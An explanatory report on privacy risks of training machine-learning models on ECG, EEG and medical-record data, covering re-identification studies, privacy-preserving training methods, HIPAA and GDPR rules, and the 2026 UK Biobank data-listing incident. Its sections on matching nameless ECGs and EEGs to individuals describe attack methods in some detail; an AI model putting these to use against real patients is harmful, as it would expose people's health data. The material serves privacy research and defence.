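# Privacy of health data in machine learning, and the case for encrypted and other privacy-preserving training

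## What health signals are, how models are trained on them and who could misuse them

Machine-learning models that read heart traces, brain recordings and medical records learn from patients' data, often from hundreds of thousands of patients. Developers usually copy data from many people or institutions into one place and train the model there, which is called centralised training. Names and other listed identifiers are removed before training, and the result is called de-identified data.

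Private facts can leak from health data even after names are removed. Someone may link a record back to the person it describes (re-identification). People with permission to use the data may copy them or use them for other purposes, and the trained model can reveal information about the patients whose data it was trained on. *Privacy-preserving collaborative machine learning in biomedical applications* (2022), a short review, notes that removing or replacing names is not always possible with biomedical data and only partly reduces the risk. Privacy-preserving training refers to methods that try to build the same models while exposing less private information.

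### The signals and the record

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity. Electrodes on the chest and limbs pick up the small voltages of each heartbeat, and the machine draws them as a waveform. A standard hospital ECG has twelve "leads", or views of the heartbeat from different angles, while a smartwatch usually records one. An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Doctors use it for neurological diagnosis, and engineers use it in brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device. Watches and fitness bands also measure the pulse by photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and tracks how much comes back as the blood volume rises and falls.

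The medical record consists of codes and text, including diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions, dates and doctors' notes. It is sensitive on its own, and it also supplies the answers that a model learns to predict from the signals. A training set for an ECG model therefore typically contains both signals and data from medical records.

### One ECG, from the electrode to the model

Hughes, Theurer and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to detect 1,243 conditions from the ECG waveform, once with data from Stanford and once with data from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles (*A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*).

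The Stanford ECGs came from ordinary care. A nurse or technician attached the electrodes, a Philips machine recorded ten seconds at 500 measurements per second on each of twelve leads (about 60,000 numbers), and a clinician read the trace and wrote an interpretation. The hospital stored the recording in its ECG system. Years later, researchers extracted it, along with 555 measurements that the Philips software had taken automatically. They took diagnosis codes from a research copy of Stanford's electronic health records and attached to each ECG every diagnosis made within 30 days of it. The university's review board approved the study and waived informed consent because the study used existing data. The researchers then filtered the signals and trained the network on Stanford's computing cluster. The Stanford set contained 954,817 ECGs from 318,316 people.

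In training, the network takes in a waveform, produces a prediction for each condition, compares the predictions with the diagnosis codes and adjusts its parameters slightly to reduce the error. This network had about 4.4 million parameters. These steps are repeated many times over the training patients' data, and the resulting parameters are the model. Anyone who receives them has something derived from the patients' data, though not the data themselves.

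So the people who could access this ECG include the technician, the clinician, the administrators of two hospital systems, the researchers and the administrators of the cluster, and the patient has met perhaps two of them. The review board judges the plan and does not need to see any traces.

With a wearable device, more parties handle the data. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026), a doctoral thesis summary, describes a stream that runs from the sensor across a network to cloud storage, remote viewing and finally joint training by several hospitals. Some of this sharing is a business choice. *TIBECG* (Chen and Seita, 2026) considers a company that keeps its diagnostic model on its own servers because the model is proprietary. The device then has to send the full waveform to get a diagnosis, whereas if it ran the model locally, it could send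 only the diagnostic scores.

### What sets physiological data apart

People cannot choose whether to give off a heartbeat, and radar can record it without their knowledge because, unlike an ECG, it needs no electrodes. *Sex and age estimation from cardiac signals captured via radar* (Foronda-Pascual, Camara and Peris-Lopez, 2025) describes a network that used the tiny chest movements sensed by radar to guess people's sex and age. It got sex right 78.4% of the time and picked the right one of two age groups (18–29 or 30–65) 72.8% of the time, though these percentages are rough because the dataset had only 30 people. A person's face and way of walking are just as involuntary, and an ordinary camera captures both.

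People can't change their heartbeat after a leak the way they can change a password. The same is true of fingerprints, faces, DNA and even dates of birth. How much harm this causes depends on how the data is used. *PPG as a Bridge* (2026) studied pulse signals as a way to log in across devices. Replaying a leaked recording did not defeat the login, plausibly because an old recording no longer matches the wearer's current pulse. The remaining concern was that the signal would expose heart rate or stress levels.

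A health signal that nobody can change poses a lasting privacy risk if it also identifies the person it came from. Researchers have matched ECGs to individuals in experiments covered in the next section. For EEG, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* that the link to the person is inherent, because the signal's features come partly from the individual's brain structure and habitual responses. Deleting the name therefore does not remove the link. DNA is at least as closely tied to the person as EEG, whereas a shopping history identifies someone through their circumstances.

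Health signals reveal more than they were recorded to measure. Chen and Seita trained separate models to predict sex and age from single leads of 6,386 hospital ECGs. For the typical lead, the sex model reached an AUC of 0.79 (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the age model was off by about 11 years. Larger datasets give better results. Foronda-Pascual and colleagues cite earlier work, with more than 700,000 patients, that predicted sex correctly 90.4% of the time and was off on age by about 7 years. Sending only diagnostic scores reduces what can be inferred but does not prevent it. From nine scores per person, Chen and Seita still predicted sex with an AUC of 0.67 and age with an error of about 14 years.

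ECGs can also reveal illness. Hughes and colleagues found 78 conditions that their networks detected well at both hospitals, many of them unrelated to the heart. At Stanford, the AUC was 0.83 for acute myeloid leukaemia and 0.82 for alcoholic liver damage. *AnyECG* (2026) aims to cover 1,172 diseases with one ECG model, and *ECG-LabWAS* (2026) screens for abnormal laboratory results from a single lead. *An Electrocardiogram Multi-task Benchmark with Comprehensive Evaluations and Insightful Findings* (2025) also covers blood pressure and potassium levels.

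An ECG does not reliably reveal that a person has liver disease. Only 765 of Stanford's 476,434 test recordings carried the diagnosis of alcoholic liver damage. Hughes and colleagues set their cutoff at a level that wrongly flags about 10% of recordings without the diagnosis. Even if a 10% cutoff caught all 765 true cases, it would also flag some 47,600 other recordings, so fewer than 2 in 100 flagged recordings would have the diagnosis. The signals of different illnesses also overlap heavily. Of the 37 non-cardiac conditions that the network detected best, 35 could be detected using only its outputs for four diseases. Much of what the network picks up may be general poor health. Still, an insurer or employer that already suspects a particular person is ill needs much less certainty than a screening programme does.

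Sun and colleagues point out that EEG recorded so that someone can steer a device by imagining a movement may also carry traces of identity, fatigue, attention, disease and emotion. *NeuroPriv* (2026) found that compact summaries of wearable EEG, sent in place of the raw signal, still leak gender, age and identity.

Chen and Seita tried to filter surplus information, such as the patient's sex, out of the ECG waveform with a network that compresses the waveform and then rebuilds it. When the network kept at least 95% of the diagnostic performance, the typical AUC for predicting sex fell only from 0.79 to 0.74, and on one chest lead from 0.847 to 0.835. The features that reveal sex seem to overlap with those that reveal disease.

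Finally, these data include many similar stretches of signal from each person. The Stanford patients averaged three ECGs each. *ECG-LabWAS* drew on 300,035 recordings from 115,921 patients in one dataset and on continuous bedside monitor recordings in the other. More recordings give an intruder more chances of a match. Protecting one recording also may not protect the person, because their other recordings look much the same. Location data are just as repetitive. The European Data Protection Board, the EU's body of privacy regulators, gives the example of nameless 24-hour tracks from a phone app in its consultation draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The tracks reveal the addresses where each user sleeps and works.

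For each of these properties, some other kind of data matches physiological signals. A genome comes closest to having them all and identifies a person better than physiological signals do, but it does not change from hour to hour, so it cannot show stress or a kidney that began to fail last month.

### Where ordinary encryption stops

Hospitals and cloud companies already encrypt health data in storage and in transit, which protects it from someone who steals a disk or taps a line. But training requires arithmetic on the waveform, and a waveform encrypted with an ordinary cipher looks like random numbers, from which a network can learn nothing. The computer therefore decrypts the data first. Yüksel points out that AES, the standard cipher for stored data, protects the data only until analysis begins. Whoever controls the computer during training can read the recordings.

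Encryption is also designed to be reversible, so the EDPB distinguishes it from anonymisation. The regulators want data holders to consider whether anyone with the encrypted files could decrypt them without the key, for instance by breaking the cipher. For health data, this risk matters over a long period because a diagnosis can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

Data are exposed during collection, transmission, storage, training and use of the finished model. When several institutions train a model together, data are also exposed when they exchange model updates. A model update is the change to the model's parameters that one participant computes from its own data, and Yüksel lists it among the things that leak. Ordinary encryption protects data during transmission and storage.

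People most easily forget the privacy risk from the finished model. Sun and colleagues describe its parameters and outputs as carriers of risk that outlive the dataset, because the model stays in circulation even if the hospital deletes every recording. In one known attack, membership inference, an attacker works out from a trained model whether a given person's data were used to train it. A later section follows such an attack on an ECG model. If all the training patients came from a cancer clinic, learning that someone's data were used also reveals their cancer diagnosis.

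### Who could misuse the data

The EDPB lists many people and organizations that might re-identify a record, including rogue employees, unethical companies, cybercriminals, journalists, intelligence agencies and the patient's own friends. It also warns against dismissing any of them for lack of a motive, since motives change and some disclosures are accidental. Five parties cover most of the cases relevant to training health models.

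| Party | What it can see when training is centralised |
|---|---|
| Outside thief | The contents of any stolen file, unless the file is encrypted and the key is safe |
| Approved insider, such as a researcher | The de-identified records in readable form, often with permission to compute on all of them |
| Cloud operator | Encrypted files in storage, and potentially the readable data while training runs on its machines |
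| Fellow hospital in a joint project | The pooled records of its partners, and the joint model |
| User of the finished model | The model's answers to any input the user chooses, and the parameters too if the developer publishes them |

Insiders are hard to guard against because the arrangement is meant to let them see the data. Institutions mostly rely on contracts to prevent insider misuse. The EDPB accepts contracts as a supplement to technical measures but not as the equivalent of a legal ban, since the parties can revise or ignore them.

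The cloud operator and the fellow hospital are usually respectable organisations, and researchers model them as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from what they see. This assumption is convenient, but a protection that holds against such a server may fail against one that sends false messages to provoke a revealing reply, so it is worth checking which kind of opponent a guarantee covers.

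These parties can also combine what they have. A thief may hold an ECG without knowing whose it is, while a colleague of the patient knows that she went to the cardiology clinic in March. Neither can do much alone, but together they might identify the ECG as hers. The EDPB therefore considers the whole chain of means for identifying someone, including skills for hire, and expects AI agents to cut the time and cost of assembling that chain.

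### The protections

A secure research platform is a controlled computing environment where approved researchers can analyse data but are not allowed to remove it. It is the protection closest to current practice, but the researchers can still read the data.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data while they stay encrypted. The machine that does the calculations never holds a readable recording, and only the owner of the key can read the result. This makes the method well suited to protecting recordings from the cloud operator.

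In split learning, the data holder runs the first layers of the network and a server runs the rest. The raw recording stays with the data holder, and the server receives only the output of the first layers.

In federated learning, each institution trains on its own data and shares only model updates, so there is no central store of recordings to steal. Because the updates can leak information about the data, projects often add secure aggregation, a protocol that lets a server compute the sum of the participants' updates without access to any individual update.

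Differential privacy mathematically limits how much one person's data can change a published result, such as a table of statistics or a model. A smaller value of its parameter, epsilon, means a stricter limit. Unlike the other methods, it protects against people who see the result, so it can limit what even a user of the finished model learns about any one person.

Since these methods work at different stages, designers can combine them. Yüksel's thesis uses standard ciphers for storage and transmission, and federated learning with homomorphically encrypted updates for joint training. The training experiment divided 21,799 public ECGs from 18,869 patients among simulated hospitals. With different patients at each hospital, the joint model reached 97.8% accuracy, against 98.5% for centralised training, and encryption increased computation by 30%. In the most complicated arrangement, where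 one participant held part of the data on every patient and also acted as the server, the increase was 1,200%. The accuracies are only a rough guide, since one of the federated arrangements scored 99.9%, above the centralised model, which is supposed to be the upper limit. The differences in computation are more informative, because they show that the same protection can add little work or be close to unusable, depending on which participants hold which data.

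### What the law counts as de-identified and as health data

In the United States, the relevant law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule covers health care providers, insurers, billing clearinghouses and the firms that work for them, so it does not apply to a smartwatch maker that is none of these.

The rule offers two routes to de-identification, set out in *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. On the first, a qualified expert determines and documents that the risk of identification by an anticipated recipient is very small. On the second, the "safe harbor", the institution removes 18 types of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone. The identifiers include names, nearly all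 places smaller than a state, every part of a date except the year, record numbers, device serial numbers, "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints", and any other unique number, characteristic or code.

The Privacy Rule no longer covers data de-identified by either method. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) acknowledges that the remaining risk "is not zero". It also says that an institution can know of published re-identification studies and still lack "actual knowledge" in the rule's sense. So a hospital that has read the literature on identifying people by their ECGs may still release ECGs under the safe harbor, provided that ECGs are not among the identifiers it must remove. The list of identifiers does not name ECGs or EEGs, and its wording leaves open whether an ECG is a biometric identifier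 or a unique characteristic under the catch-all.

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines health data by what they reveal about a person rather than by a list of fields. The definition covers personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal their health status. The recitals, reproduced in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), extend this to information about a person's physiological state from any source, such as a medical device. A heart trace can therefore qualify whether it comes from a watch or a hospital. The GDPR prohibits processing such data by default, with exceptions that include explicit consent, medical care, public health and scientific research with safeguards.

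Replacing names with codes, which the GDPR calls pseudonymisation, does not exempt data from the regulation. Only anonymous data are exempt, meaning data from which nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given the cost, time and available technology. Under the EDPB's draft, whether data are anonymous can depend on who holds them. Patient records without names may be anonymous for an independent research institute but still personal data for the hospital that sent them.

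The draft gives reasons to think ECGs could be either easy or hard to re-identify. Its rule of thumb is that re-identification works best against individual records with many values in fine detail, and each ECG recording contains 60,000 numbers. But the draft also suggests that records of a physiological state may be hard to link to other datasets if many patients have similar values and the state is likely to vary over time. A momentary heart rate fits that description well. Whether a full ECG does depends on how reliably someone can match two recordings of the same heart made months or years apart.

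## Finding a person by their heartbeat in a database without names

A neural network can usually tell that two ECGs come from the same person, even when they were recorded a year apart. In *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025) tested what an intruder could do with such a network. The team, mostly at Imperial College London, used 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had between 4 and 75 recordings, all made during routine care.

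### How the network compares two heartbeats

The researchers first reduced each ten-second recording to one typical beat, the median of all the beats in it. This discards most of the information about heart rate and rhythm but keeps the shape of the beat. They also dropped four of the twelve leads, which can be calculated from two of the others.

They then trained a Siamese neural network, a design common in face and voice recognition. It consists of identical copies of one network, each of which turns a different ECG into a list of 128 numbers called an embedding. The distance between two embeddings measures how different the two ECGs are. It works like the distance between two points on a map, but in 128 dimensions.

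The network learns which differences matter from sets of three ECGs. One is the anchor (A), another comes from the same patient (the positive, P) and the last comes from someone else (the negative, N). For each set, the training procedure calculates a triplet loss, whose usual form is

$$\text{loss} = \max\left(0,\; d(A,P)^2 - d(A,N)^2 + m\right)$$

where d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the stranger's ECG lies far enough beyond the patient's own, and m sets how far is enough. Until then, each training step changes the network's parameters so as to pull the patient's two ECGs together and push the stranger's away. The team concentrated on hard triplets, in which the stranger's ECG closely resembles the anchor, because the network has little left to learn from easy ones.

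Because the network learns a general measure of similarity, it also works on people who were not in its training data. The team tested it on 21,737 such patients, using about 2.7 million pairs of ECGs from the same person and as many pairs from different people. It classified 91.7% of the pairs correctly, recognising 89.8% of the same-person pairs and rejecting 93.6% of the others.

That isn't enough to pick one person out of a large database. If the network wrongly accepts 6.4% of strangers, a search through 20,000 ECGs returns about 1,280 strangers along with the right person. An intruder does better to ignore the network's yes-or-no decisions and look for the single closest match.

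### Searching for one person among thousands

The researchers simulated this search in a "motivated intruder" test, a name taken from a 2012 code of practice by the UK's privacy regulator. For each test patient, they took one ECG as the named reference and hid another among strangers' ECGs. The network measured the distance from the reference to every ECG in the set. The search succeeded only if the closest ECG was the patient's own.

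| ECGs in the set | Success by chance | ECG alone | With sex | With age bracket | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 79.2% | 82.8% | 88.9% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 62.6% | 66.4% | 74.7% | 78.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 45.0% | 48.2% | 56.9% | 60.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 40.0% | 43.1% | 51.3% | 54.7% |

An intruder who knows the person's sex or decade of age can discard everyone who doesn't fit. The decade helps more because it rules out more people. De-identified records often include both. The HIPAA safe harbor lets hospitals keep a patient's sex and any age up to 89.

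The success rate falls as the set grows because each added person's ECG might closely resemble the target's. In this test, every tenfold increase in size lowered the rate by about 17 percentage points. If the decline continued at the same pace, the network would still find about 28% of people among 100,000 ECGs, but that figure is only a guess. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, compared ways of forecasting such declines and found that simple curve-fitting, including straight lines of this kind, is often far off. In their worked example, a technique that identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000 identifies only about 21% among 10,000. The ECG network's success rate starts lower but falls much more slowly.

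People with healthy hearts are easier to identify. Among 1,000 ECGs that cardiologists had judged normal, the network found the right one 72.5% of the time, or 87.5% when it also used sex and age. Among ECGs showing left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that delays the signal to the left side of the heart and reshapes the main spike of the beat, it found the right one only 44.6% of the time. Macierzanka and colleagues suggest that the fault makes different people's beats look more alike, or makes the trace more sensitive to electrode placement. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, reduced accuracy less (to 54.2%), possibly because it leaves more of the beat's individual shape intact.

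The team also trained a network on normal ECGs alone, and it did worse than the first. They take this as a sign that the first network had learned to disregard the effects of disease. But the normal subset was far smaller, so having less training data could explain the result equally well.

Matching works better on normal ECGs, and volunteers in databases such as UK Biobank tend to be healthier than hospital patients, so their ECGs may be easier to match than we would expect from the overall figures. UK Biobank has called for better evidence on re-identification.

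Matching a patient's consecutive outpatient ECGs gets slightly harder as the time between them grows. The network matched 96.8% of pairs recorded at least a month apart and 95.7% of those at least a year apart. It matched fewer when the researchers compared every ECG with the patient's first ever recording (86.2%), or an outpatient ECG with one from a hospital stay (85.5%). A large change in the heart seems to matter more than the time between recordings. For one patient, the network failed to match two ECGs from the same day because the shape of the beat had changed in between.

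So a full ECG does not fit the EDPB's description of a physiological state that varies too much to link. But the intruder test may somewhat overstate the network's accuracy. The researchers chose each patient's two ECGs at random with no minimum gap, so some pairs probably came from a single hospital stay. An intruder would probably do worse with a five-year-old ECG of someone who has since had a heart attack.

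The intruder also needs to know when to trust a match. The researchers measured certainty by the gap between the closest ECG and the second closest, since a larger gap makes the closest ECG more likely to be the right one. Using separate patients, they set a threshold above which the closest ECG was correct 95% of the time. In the test, 49.2% of searches among 100 ECGs exceeded the threshold, and 98.8% of those were correct. Among 1,000 ECGs, 28.9% exceeded it, and 98.7% of those were correct.

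This makes the attack more dangerous than its average success rate suggests. An intruder searching among 1,000 people would be wrong more than a third of the time, but could discard the doubtful matches and act on the rest with little risk of error. The team did not report the score for sets of 10,000 or 20,000.

The network has been tested on patients from only one hospital. It also needs at least eight of the leads in a twelve-lead ECG, so the results do not carry over directly to a smartwatch, which records a single lead.

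### What the intruder must already have

Matching two nameless ECGs does not reveal a name unless the pattern can also be linked to a name held somewhere else. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI research*, coined the term "pseudo-reidentification" for finding a pattern unique to one person without learning who that person is. They list nine studies since 2017 that identified people from ECGs with accuracies between 91% and 100%, all on public databases without names. Those accuracies are far higher than the Imperial team's, but the databases were often tiny. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia database, which appears more than once in the list, has 47 people.

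The Imperial attack links a person to their record through a reference ECG already known to be theirs. Many people could have one, including staff at any hospital that has treated the target, a company that stores customers' recordings, or a thief who has broken into either. What they learn depends on what else the database stores with the ECG. If it holds only ECGs, they learn almost nothing new. Macierzanka and colleagues worry that a researcher who has an acquaintance's ECG could find the matching record in a research database, along with the person's medical history and genetic data.

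The attack also assumes that the target is in the database. An intruder can sometimes learn this easily, because volunteers mention that they have joined a study or because the database covers every patient of the only hospital in town. Membership inference is another way to find out. If the target is absent, the network still returns the closest ECG, which belongs to a stranger. The researchers tested the certainty score only with the target present, so it is unknown how often a stranger's ECG would score high enough to be accepted as a match.

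### When the target may not be in the database

*Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Wang, Khatibi and colleagues, 2025) dropped this assumption. It used a transformer, a network that cuts a stretch of ECG into short patches and learns how they relate to one another. The network calculates a probability for each person it was trained to recognize, and if the highest falls below a threshold, it classifies the ECG as coming from someone new.

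The researchers report 85% accuracy in re-identifying people. At their preferred threshold, the network misclassified 15.6% of unknown people as known and 12.8% of known people as unknown.

These figures come from different parts of the paper and do not describe one consistent attack. The 85% comes from a comparison with simpler models. In the scenario that the researchers call realistic, where the attacker does not know who is in the database, accuracy was 74%. Another table gives the two error rates as 12% and 18%. Both error rates also fall as the threshold rises, which is odd because a stricter threshold should reject more of the people the network knows as well as more strangers. The number of participants is also uncertain, since the abstract gives 109 and the table of datasets adds up to 106.

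If the 15.6% figure holds, false matches would far outnumber true ones in many realistic searches. Suppose an attacker has named ECGs of 1,000 people, of whom 10 are in the database. The network would wrongly match about 154 of the 990 people who are not in the database and correctly recognise at most 9 of the 10 who are, so only about 5% of its matches would be right. The attack becomes much more useful when the attacker has other reasons to think someone is in the data.

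The network may also partly recognise where a recording came from. The participants come from five public datasets, which hospitals and laboratories recorded with different equipment at rates from 128 to 1,000 measurements per second. The datasets cover different conditions, such as heart failure in one and dangerous fast rhythms in another. The researchers converted everything to 250 measurements per second, but this does not erase the differences. For example, a recording made at 128 measurements per second still contains no frequencies above 64 Hz. One dataset has only seven people, so a network that recognised its equipment would have only seven candidates left.

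Recognising the dataset cannot explain the whole result, because a network that always identified the right one and then picked a person from it at random would be correct about 5% of the time. But individual recordings also differ in things such as noise level and the exact position of the electrodes. The researchers describe the attacker as training on part of each known person's ECG, which suggests that the training and test segments often came from the same recording. If so, the network could learn features of the recording session as well as of the heartbeat.

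This happens with EEG. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, plotted the embeddings of a network trained to recognise people and found that they also clustered by headset and session. Wang and colleagues don't report results for each dataset separately, which would have been a simple check. The Imperial study is less prone to the problem because its data come from one hospital, with many separate recordings per patient. Testing the linkage study's question on the Imperial data would be more convincing than either study alone.

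### Recognising people by their EEG

People can also be identified from their EEG, with a similar pattern of results. Accuracy is nearly perfect in small experiments but weaker over time. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment that identified people with 98.96% accuracy among 102 participants as they imagined speaking, but it concludes that identifying people reliably over long periods is still difficult. *Bridging Privacy and Utility* (2025) cites accuracies above 95% among 109 people, and a test that recognised 12 users almost a year later from ten seconds of signal.

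Fallahi and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 345 people and 6,007 sessions. They trained networks on 230 of these people and tested them on 100 others, as if each were logging in with their brainwaves. The equal error rate, which is the error at the setting where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the real user, was 6.7% after a day and 14.3% after a year. At 6.7%, the networks would wrongly match about 67 strangers in a database of 1,000 people, so they too would need to rank candidates. These results used one second of EEG at a time. Using four seconds cut the error by about 40%, and someone with a full clinical recording would have many minutes.

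When enrolment and login used two particular headsets of different makes, the error rose to between 39% and 44%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing. Very few people in the training data had used both headsets, so more data might reduce the error.

Researchers disagree about whether a leaked EEG is a permanent problem. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *TopoCryptoEEG*, call the signal non-renewable. Fallahi and colleagues point out that a login system can get a different brain response by showing users a different stimulus. That helps the company running the system more than it helps a patient whose clinical recording is already in a database. Removing identifying information from the signal before release is also difficult. *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG* (2026) proposes a defence for one common way of summarising EEG, but warns that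 attackers who read the released signal in other ways can still identify people.

In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026), Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues asked specialists to rate the risk from different kinds of brain data on a scale from 1 to 5. Raw EEG scored 3 for singling out a person's data and 2 for re-identification. The second score was lower mainly because few public databases of named brain recordings exist for an intruder to match against. Pernet and colleagues also complain that many papers report "re-identification" or "fingerprinting" when they have only shown that brain data are unique to each person, and that data protection officers take these terms literally.

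The panel consisted of brain-imaging researchers, whose field relies on shared data, but their point about reference databases is sound. It is less reassuring for ECGs, because hospitals record them far more often than EEGs and keep them with the patient's name. Watch companies hold customers' ECGs too. None of these collections is public, but an insider or a thief could still use one as a reference database.

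### The case for sharing the data anyway

Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, accept that de-identification is imperfect but argue that hospitals should still share de-identified data widely, because restricting it would harm more patients than sharing it does. One of their main examples is MIMIC, a database of more than 50,000 intensive care admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess, the same hospital whose ECGs the Imperial team used. Researchers have used MIMIC in thousands of publications. For brain scans, Pernet and colleagues cite an estimate that one sharing initiative led to 913 publications, and that collecting the data for them from scratch would have cost between $0.89 billion and $1.71 billion.

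The advocates weigh these benefits against a short record of harm. Seastedt and colleagues searched more than 10,000 US news sources over five years and found 186 stories about re-identification. Only 23 described an actual case, and none of those involved health data. They also rely on *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). That review found only six published attacks on health data, according to the summary in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*. Most of the attacks were demonstrations by researchers, and only one targeted data de-identified to a recognised standard. It succeeded for 0.013% of records, or about 1 in 7,700.

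Criminals also have much more to gain from stealing hospital records than de-identified research files. Between late 2019 and late 2021, hacking accounted for 72% of the large US health-data breaches that Seastedt and colleagues analysed. Hospital records contain names, addresses and financial details, which a thief can use to take out loans, while de-identified files contain none of these.

The argument about fairness is more speculative, but more important if it is right. Medical models work best for the kinds of people in their training data, and Seastedt and colleagues note that about 70% of US data comes from three wealthy states. They expect stricter rules to raise the cost of contributing data, which rich countries can afford but poor ones often cannot. As a result, they predict, future models would fit patients in poor countries even worse, though they admit that no data directly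 support this. They also doubt that federated learning would solve the problem, because bias is harder to detect when each institution sees only its own patients.

The measure the Imperial network uses to find a person in a database might also help doctors notice that a patient is getting worse. Among patients with two ECGs about six months apart, those whose ECGs had changed more were more likely to die, even after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The researchers needed hundreds of thousands of patients' ECGs to develop the measure.

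The evidence of little harm is weaker than it appears. Someone who re-identifies a neighbour or a job applicant has reason to keep quiet, so news stories and journal articles will miss most such cases. The systematic review also dates from 2011, before the networks described above existed, so it cannot measure the risk they pose. Its authors have a financial interest in the question. In a 2015 correction, they disclosed that all four do paid consulting on de-identification and that El Emam founded the company Privacy Analytics. This doesn't make their count wrong, but it is a reason to want a newer, independent one.

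Seastedt and colleagues also argue that matching two records of the same patient is not yet re-identification. They were responding to an experiment with chest X-rays, which Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) later published as *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*. The neural network in that experiment achieved an AUC of 0.994 at telling whether two X-rays showed the same person. Seastedt and colleagues are right that an attacker still needs a second dataset with names or other private information, but the hospital breaches they describe could supply one. Each theft of named records adds to the data that someone could match against research records.

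*Health Data in an Open World* (2017) rebuts a related defence, that an attacker can never be sure of a match because a record that is unique in a dataset might have a lookalike outside it. If the attacker already knows that the target is in the dataset, and knows the facts that make the target's record unique, the match is correct whether or not a lookalike exists elsewhere. An attacker may not need to be sure, either, since an employer who is fairly confident that a record belongs to an applicant can hire someone else.

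*Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* (2026) finds broad agreement that such data are valuable to science and that data holders should consider the risk of re-identification before releasing them. People disagree mainly about how much to release and on what conditions. The Imperial team wants small ECG datasets treated as identifiable, but does not see its network as an imminent threat to large research databases. The certainty score makes dataset size a less reliable guide to risk, because even when most searches fail, an intruder can have good reason to trust some of the matches.

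Hallaj and colleagues describe how AI-READI, a US diabetes study that shares participants' ECGs, eye scans and glucose readings, tries to find a compromise. Anyone who wants the public version must log in with a verified identity, accept a licence that forbids re-identification and have their name and purpose posted online. Each file carries a hidden watermark, so the study can trace a leaked copy to the person who downloaded it. These measures make intruders easier to catch, but they don't stop a determined one from running a matching network on their own computer.

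The public version also leaves out sex, genetic data and health records. Leaving out sex does little to prevent a match, since knowing it raised the Imperial network's success rate by only three or four percentage points, and other networks can estimate it from the ECG. People are much better protected by the removal of genetic data and health records, because an intruder who finds the right ECG then learns far less about them.

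## The 2026 sale listings of UK Biobank data

In April 2026, sellers on a Chinese online marketplace offered health records of volunteers in UK Biobank, a research charity that holds data on 500,000 people in Great Britain. The volunteers joined between 2006 and 2010 and agreed to let researchers around the world use their data for health research in the public interest. The charity had shared the records with hospitals whose research projects it had approved, so nobody had to hack its systems to get them.

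The fullest account is a June report (UK Biobank, 2026) by an Oversight Committee that the charity's board set up. All five members already sat on UK Biobank committees, though they hired an outside risk expert to comment on the incident. The committee was frank about several failures, including how long it took to tell the volunteers.

### Three listings

On 14 April, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about a listing on Xianyu, an Alibaba-owned site where people sell to each other. Staff then went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

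The first listing advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including their coded diagnoses. Staff posed as buyers and received screenshots from the seller. UK Biobank's internal systems can show which project received a given set of records, so a few rows in a screenshot can be enough to trace a leak. The records in these screenshots came from a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. Its lead researcher reported that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had logged in with a colleague's credentials, exported the data and offered them for sale. The third listing led to Tongji Hospital, where the lead researcher similarly reported that a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account.

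The screenshot in the second listing contained coded participant numbers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. The project's lead researcher examined the seller's dataset and said it was not the one the project had received. UK Biobank agreed and traced the dataset to a project at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. Nobody has explained how the Beijing project's numbers got into the screenshot.

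Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank's committee believes that nobody bought the data, but the evidence for this is thin. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, a letter to participants, the chief executive wrote only that the charity had been "advised" that there were no sales. Xianyu does not deliver data itself, and sellers use other channels, such as an online storage drive, so the site's records might miss a transfer arranged elsewhere. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of real records from the third listing, so at least one seller did hand over data. The committee also acknowledges that it relied heavily on the hospitals' own accounts and knows nothing about the sellers' motives.

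UK Biobank might never have found the listings without the anonymous email. It was already paying a company to watch the internet and the dark web for its data, but none of its monitoring had found the listings.

### What the tables contained

According to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), a minister told the House of Commons that the data could include sex, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples. The data did not include names, addresses, full dates of birth or NHS numbers. UK Biobank also withholds rare occupations, doctors' unedited notes and the name of the hospital that admitted a patient. It gives out home locations only on request, usually rounded to the nearest kilometre, or to the nearest ten kilometres where few people live.

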